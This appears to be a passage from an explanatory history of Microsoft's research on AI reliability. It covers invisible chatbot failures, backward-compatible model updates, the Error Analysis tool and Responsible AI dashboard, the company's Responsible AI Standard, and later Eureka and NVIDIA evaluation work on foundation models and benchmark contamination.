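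All these methods also require knowing which outputs were failures, and chatbot developers cannot rely on users to point them out. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They sorted these failures into eight recurring types. When they replaced the chatbots' 2024-era replies with replies from three current models, failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible and the mix of types stayed about the same. Users never saw the replacement replies, so the share of those failures that were invisible is an estimate. Still, the result suggests that a broad description of failures can remain useful after the model that produced them has been replaced.

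### Updates that introduce new errors

People who work with an AI system learn from experience where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues imagine a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

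Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one 85, but the new one fails on 10 that the old one had right:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. A score of 1 would mean that the update had introduced no new errors.

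The researchers built a game to test whether compatibility matters to people. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

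After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin might err only on small blue squares, for example, and their results improved. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they did worse than they would have with the old Marvin because they had to relearn its weaknesses. The researchers designed the game so that workers couldn't judge the objects themselves. A doctor can sometimes recognise a bad prediction, so the game may overstate the harm to experts.

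Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then trained replacements on 5,000. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Prediction | AUC, old model | AUC, new model | Compatibility |
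|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Failure to repay a loan | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On hospital deaths, the better model got 60% of the old model's correct answers wrong.

The remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose changes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

new loss = L + λ × 1[old model right] × L

*L* is the ordinary loss on a case, and the bracket is 1 if the old model got that case right and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts double. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's confidence scores, but this worked less well, partly because the new model can copy the old one's mistakes. With the penalty for new errors, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly. Beyond roughly the middle of the range they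 tested, the drop in accuracy became much clearer.

A developer could improve that trade-off by adapting the penalty to each user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested eight ways of doing so and reported that choosing the best one for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, with gains of 60.5% for one user and 3.9% for another. Some of the eight made the trade-off worse on average. In the 2022 review, Microsoft put the gain at up to 300% for specific users, but a maximum is little help in estimating the typical gain.

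Updates can also break other software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) first measured how much incompatibility arises by chance. They trained pairs of credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second model in a pair misclassified 5.5% of the examples that the first had classified correctly.

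They added another score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the example of 100 cases, it is 5/15, or 0.33, so two thirds of the errors are new. This score is useful when the new model is very accurate, because such a model makes too few errors to lower the compatibility score much, even if all of them are new.

Larger training sets often contain more wrong labels, and these can be concentrated in one part of the data. In a test with film reviews, the researchers flipped many of the labels on comedies. At some levels of this label noise, the updated model improved on both positive and negative reviews but got worse on comedies. At one such level, comedies made up 59.5% of the reviews that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, compared with 20% when no labels were flipped. An engineer who examined those reviews could have found the problem without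 already knowing to check comedies.

Another experiment simulated a company that uses text recognition to catch fraudulent receipts. The company keeps a list of fake names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. An update trained on more data, some of it with confused labels for similar characters, raised the recogniser's accuracy from 64% to 77% and kept 89% of the old correct answers. But its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had not altered any of its labels. They estimated the chance of misreading a name as

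1 − (accuracy on character 1 × accuracy on character 2 × …)

For "Nlke", a fake "Nike" with an *l* in place of the *i*, this rose from 55% to 86.4%. The formula assumes that a single misread character defeats the check.

The penalty for new errors only partly solved the problem of bad labels. When the researchers swapped labels between cars and trucks, the penalty raised compatibility and overall accuracy, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below overall accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues also accept that some incompatibility is harmless. If the cases the updated model newly gets wrong are rare in use and little depends on them, a team may reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

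## From research to engineering tools and company rules, 2019 to 2026

Most of these methods began as research code tested on public datasets. Whether product teams needed them was a separate question, and Kamar and Nushi helped to answer it in a study of Microsoft's own engineers. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI. They received 551 replies. (The study mentions an internal system called AEther, which is software for running data and training pipelines and not the committee.)

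The researchers sorted the difficulties that people described into categories, and ranked them by how often they came up among respondents with little, medium and long experience of AI. Some of the ranks were:

| Difficulty | Least experienced third | Middle third | Most experienced third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
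| Fitting AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Changing, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Data was the most common difficulty at every level of experience. Beginners rarely mentioned evaluating and updating models, but the most experienced group mentioned it almost four times as often. Amershi and colleagues think this is because experienced engineers get the harder work. The respondents were people who had joined an AI mailing list and chose to reply. The ranks show how often they mentioned each problem, not how much time or money it took.

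The teams already kept scorecards with several measures for each experimental release and built test sets to capture what a model ought to do. One respondent described having a person look at the errors in a category where the model did poorly and guess at the cause. Pandora automated part of this work, but it was only a research prototype. Teams also wanted tools that covered the whole process, from collecting data to monitoring a released model, because a change at one stage could cause problems at others.

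### From Error Terrain Analysis to Error Analysis

In December 2019, Nushi said on the Microsoft Research podcast that she and Kamar were building a tool called Error Terrain Analysis with many people from the Ethics and Society team. She used "terrain" to describe how errors vary across the data. The terrain is flat where the cases are easy and similar, and mountainous where the data are diverse and the error rate rises and falls.

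The tool required engineers to start storing the model's result on every test example as well as the final score. With the individual results, a program can search for groups with many errors, such as the short-haired women whom the gender-recognition software misclassified.

Microsoft released the tool as open source in February 2021 under the shorter name Error Analysis. According to Nushi's announcement, *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (2021), the work began with research that she, Kamar and Horvitz led. Two engineering teams then joined, the responsible AI tooling team in Azure Machine Learning (Microsoft's platform for building models) and the Analysis Platform team in Mixed Reality. Nushi also thanks "partners at Microsoft Aether Committee and Microsoft Mixed Reality" for help and expertise, naming four people without specifying who came from Aether.

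Nushi demonstrated the tool on census records. A model used details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was wrong for 23.65% of people.

The tool can break that figure down in two ways. In the first, the user picks one or two features and gets a heatmap, a grid in which darker red cells have more errors. Here the heatmap showed error rates of up to 83% among people with more education, and more errors for men than for women. The user has to guess which features matter, so a heatmap is best for checking an existing suspicion.

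The second is a decision tree like Pandora's. On the census data, it identified married people with a capital gain above 4,401 and more than 12 years of education as a cohort with an error rate of 96.77%.

That rate does not show how much the cohort matters, since 30 errors among 31 people and 300 among 310 both give 96.77%. The tool therefore also reports each cohort's size and its error coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the cohort.

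An invented example with 1,000 people and 200 errors shows the difference:

| Cohort (invented) | People | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 300 | 120 | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 680 | 62 | 9% | 31% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% |

Correcting every error in cohort A would lower the overall error rate from 20% to 18.2%, while correcting only half the errors in cohort B would lower it to 14%. A team might still start with A if mistakes there could injure someone, because neither error rate nor error coverage measures harm.

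After finding a cohort, the user can look for a cause. In the census data, relatively few people had more than 12 years of education, and most of those who did earned over $50,000, while most people in the data as a whole did not. A model that had learned to predict low incomes too readily would make mistakes on exactly this cohort. The tool also shows which features most influence the model's predictions (here, marital status and years of education) and lets the user change one person's details. The model wrongly predicted a low income for one 32-year-old, but gave the right answer when the user changed the age to 42. This shows something about how the model uses age, but doesn't show whether the person would earn more in ten years.

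The example is a demonstration, not a result about a serious product. Nushi used a very small model with only three decision trees, and a model with more trees might not have failed in the same place.

### One dashboard for several tools

Error Analysis examines a single model, while BackwardCompatibilityML, another open-source tool from the same period, deals with model updates. It applies the research on compatibility scores to train a new model to avoid errors that the old one did not make, and it shows where the new model has improved or got worse. *In pursuit of responsible AI*, by Nushi and Kamar, presents both tools as ways to put Microsoft's reliability and safety principle into practice.

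According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how the tools came about, Azure Machine Learning's customers asked for ways to explain models, validate them and check them for unfairness. Mehrnoosh Sameki, who led the platform's responsible AI tooling team, and her colleagues passed these requests to the researchers. Microsoft Research, Aether and Azure Machine Learning then worked together to add Error Analysis and two other tools to the platform.

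The customers next asked to use the tools together. The researchers and the Azure team met every week for two to three months to design a shared interface, which became the Responsible AI dashboard. Microsoft's *Building AI responsibly from research to practice* announced it in December 2021. It combines five tools:

- Error Analysis finds cohorts with many errors.
- Fairlearn measures and reduces unfair differences between groups.
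- InterpretML shows how a model reaches its answers.
- DiCE looks for changes to a case that would change the model's answer.
- EconML estimates the effects of actions, to help people make decisions.

A user can find a weak cohort with the first and examine the same cohort with the others. BackwardCompatibilityML was not among the five, although Nushi had announced ten months earlier that the team was working to integrate it.

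Two more tools, which Microsoft Research developed with Aether, followed in 2023. The Responsible AI Mitigations Library helps engineers repair the data for a particular cohort, such as one with too few examples or poor ones. The Responsible AI Tracker records each attempted repair and compares the resulting models cohort by cohort. If a traffic sign detector fails in snow, an engineer could add photos of snowy signs, retrain the model, and use the Tracker to check that the new model hasn't become worse in rain. This check applies the concern behind the compatibility score to cohorts.

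Nushi said turning research into tools meant giving up some ideas, including ones "so fancy that they cannot be used in the real world". Designers and user-experience researchers helped work out what data scientists would need.

In May 2023 Microsoft extended the dashboard to text and images in a preview release. In one demonstration, a model that finds objects in photos did worse at detecting people in bright images. Dividing the photos into five levels of brightness instead of three placed the weakness among the very brightest. But the demonstration used only 44 photos, so the five groups would average fewer than nine each, which gives less evidence that the weakness is real than three larger groups would.

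The image version also includes D-RISE, which covers random parts of a photo, reruns the detector, and records how much its score changes. After many rounds, it can map the areas the detection depends on. When the model detected skis, the map also highlighted the skier's legs, which suggests that the model relied partly on the person. The model mistook a pair of skis hanging on a wall for a surfboard. D-RISE comes closer to testing causes than a decision tree does, because it alters the photo and records the effect. But it explains one detection at a time, so an engineer would still need more photos of skis without people to find out how common the error is.

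### Who built the tools, and who uses them

Microsoft has given Aether varying amounts of credit for the tools. In February 2021 Nushi thanked it for help with Error Analysis. That December Microsoft wrote that Aether and Microsoft Research had recognised the need for such tools several years earlier and had "coordinated and supported their creation". A later Microsoft Research project page lists Aether as a collaborator on Error Analysis, the dashboard and BackwardCompatibilityML. The account of the 2023 tools also mentions an "incubation team" within Aether that worked with the researchers. Together these accounts are good evidence that Aether helped build the tools, but none of them mentions the working group on reliability and safety. For the image version of the dashboard, Microsoft credits Microsoft Research, its AI Platform division and a training programme for recent graduates, but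 not Aether.

There is less evidence that Microsoft's own product teams used the tools. The requests that Sameki described came from Azure's customers. The best evidence comes from Mixed Reality, whose Analysis Platform team had spent several years building internal software for this kind of analysis before it contributed to Error Analysis. That suggests a product division needed to study its models' failures and did so. It does not show how many teams used the released tool, or that any team changed or held back a product because of what it found.

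Error Analysis remained part of Azure Machine Learning's documentation in June 2026. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes the same tree, heatmap and measures as the 2021 announcement. The page still carries a notice that Microsoft will change its feedback system "throughout 2024", so the page's presence online is weak evidence that anyone is still developing the tool.

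### What the company's rules require

The Responsible AI Standard sets requirements for Microsoft's teams, unlike the tools, which teams can ignore. The version Microsoft published in June 2022 has three goals for reliability and safety.

The first concerns the conditions in which a system should work. A team must identify the factors that affect the system's reliability, such as input quality, and document an acceptable range for each. For the program that examines moles, one factor would be lighting, and the team would have to establish how dark a photo can be before the answer becomes unreliable. The team must also set acceptable error rates and give customers the information they need to use the system safely.

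The second goal requires the team to define the failures it can predict, including false positives and false negatives, and describe how they would affect people in each intended use. A false negative here is a cancerous mole that the program classifies as harmless. If a failure is likely to hurt someone, the team must document how it will manage that failure. The third goal requires monitoring after release so that the team can find and correct problems its tests missed.

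These goals partly overlap with the research. An engineer could use Error Analysis to find the conditions that raise the error rate, then record them under the first goal. But the second goal covers only failures that a team can predict. Much of Kamar's research was about failures that teams can't predict, which the Standard leaves mainly to monitoring. Monitoring may also miss these failures if the model is confident and nobody checks its answers.

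Microsoft credits Aether's experts with helping to write the Standard as a whole. This credit does not establish who wrote the reliability goals, and the goals' overlap in subject with the research is not enough to trace them to the working group or to particular papers. Nushi and Kamar also describe influence in the other direction, saying that lessons from founding and applying Microsoft's principles shaped their research on reliability.

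### Evaluating foundation models

The census model makes one kind of prediction, and its data have columns, such as age and education, that a tool can use to form cohorts. A foundation model, such as a large language model, can attempt almost any task in words. Developers usually compare these models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Like any average, a benchmark score can hide where a model performs poorly.

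Eureka, a Microsoft Research project that Nushi and colleagues released in 2024, applied disaggregated evaluation to foundation models. The team compared 12 leading models on difficult tests of language and image understanding, and reported results separately for each skill and kind of question. No model was best at everything. The team also compared newer and older models within the Claude, GPT and Llama families, and found that in each family the newer model in some cases did worse on more than 10% of the examples. The problem of backward compatibility had therefore carried over to foundation models.

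A second Eureka study, in April 2025, looked at inference-time scaling, or letting a model do more computation while it answers. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. The study tested nine models, some reasoning and some conventional, on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, science, calendar planning and navigating a space. Nushi summarised the results in a series of posts. The reasoning models did much better overall, but the improvement was again uneven. On GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, most of it came from physics, while chemistry and biology lagged behind.

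The researchers also used tasks whose difficulty they could control. One was the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities and gets harder as cities are added. Another was 3SAT, which involves determining whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. The reasoning models could solve simple versions, but their advantage shrank as the problems got harder. On the hardest routes, they stopped writing longer chains of reasoning. The models dated from early 2025 and later ones are far more capable, so the test design is likely to stay useful longer than the scores.

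Models that used more tokens, the pieces of words they read and write, were not necessarily more accurate. The cost of the same task also varied so much between runs that developers could not easily predict it.

All the models could find much better solutions when the researchers took the best of five attempts. Some improvement is to be expected from chance alone. If a model solves a problem half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is right is

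1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

But to benefit in practice, a user must be able to tell which of the five is right. That is easy for a 3SAT solution, which a program can check, and much harder for a medical opinion.

Nushi also objected to reporting scores on tiny benchmarks without error bars. AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, has about 30 questions a year in the versions that developers use. If a model gets 80% of them right, and the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is

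√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073

or about seven percentage points. A lead of three points over a rival, roughly one question, could easily be luck. Nushi found that accuracy varied a lot even between experiments that each averaged five runs. The same arithmetic limits disaggregated evaluation, because every cohort is smaller than the benchmark it comes from.

### Nushi's and Kamar's later posts

By the end of 2025 Nushi had left Microsoft for the chip maker NVIDIA, which her profile lists as her employer. Her evaluation team there presented NeMo Evaluator at a research conference in December 2025. Chlebus (2026), who manages model evaluation at NVIDIA, describes it as an open-source tool for reproducible measurements. After the conference, Nushi published instructions for using it to repeat NVIDIA's tests of one of its language models, Nemotron 3 Nano.

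Her team also presented CoDeC, which tests whether a model has already seen a benchmark during training. A model that has memorised the questions can score well without having the skill they are meant to measure. CoDeC gives the model a question, first alone and then with a few other examples from the same benchmark. The examples usually raise the model's confidence if the benchmark is new to it, but its confidence stays about the same or falls if it saw the benchmark in training. In controlled experiments, CoDeC reliably detected exposure to a benchmark as a whole, which is a weaker claim than identifying the individual questions a model has memorised.

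Kamar stayed at Microsoft longer. In April 2026 her Microsoft Research profile still listed her as managing director of AI Frontiers, the lab where Nushi had also worked. In an update dated 14 September 2026 on its *AI Frontiers* page, Microsoft Research announced that the lab was now part of Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models.

John Langford, who helped found the lab and worked on the inference-time scaling study, left after the move. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he argues that Microsoft AI's leaders cared about making models larger and had little interest in research. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft Research's position that the lab would continue its work in the new structure. Langford also writes that every other founding member of the lab's leadership "seems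 to have come to a similar conclusion", which could mean that they had left or only that they shared his view. He does not name Kamar, and her profile predates the move, so it is uncertain whether she still leads the lab or works at Microsoft.
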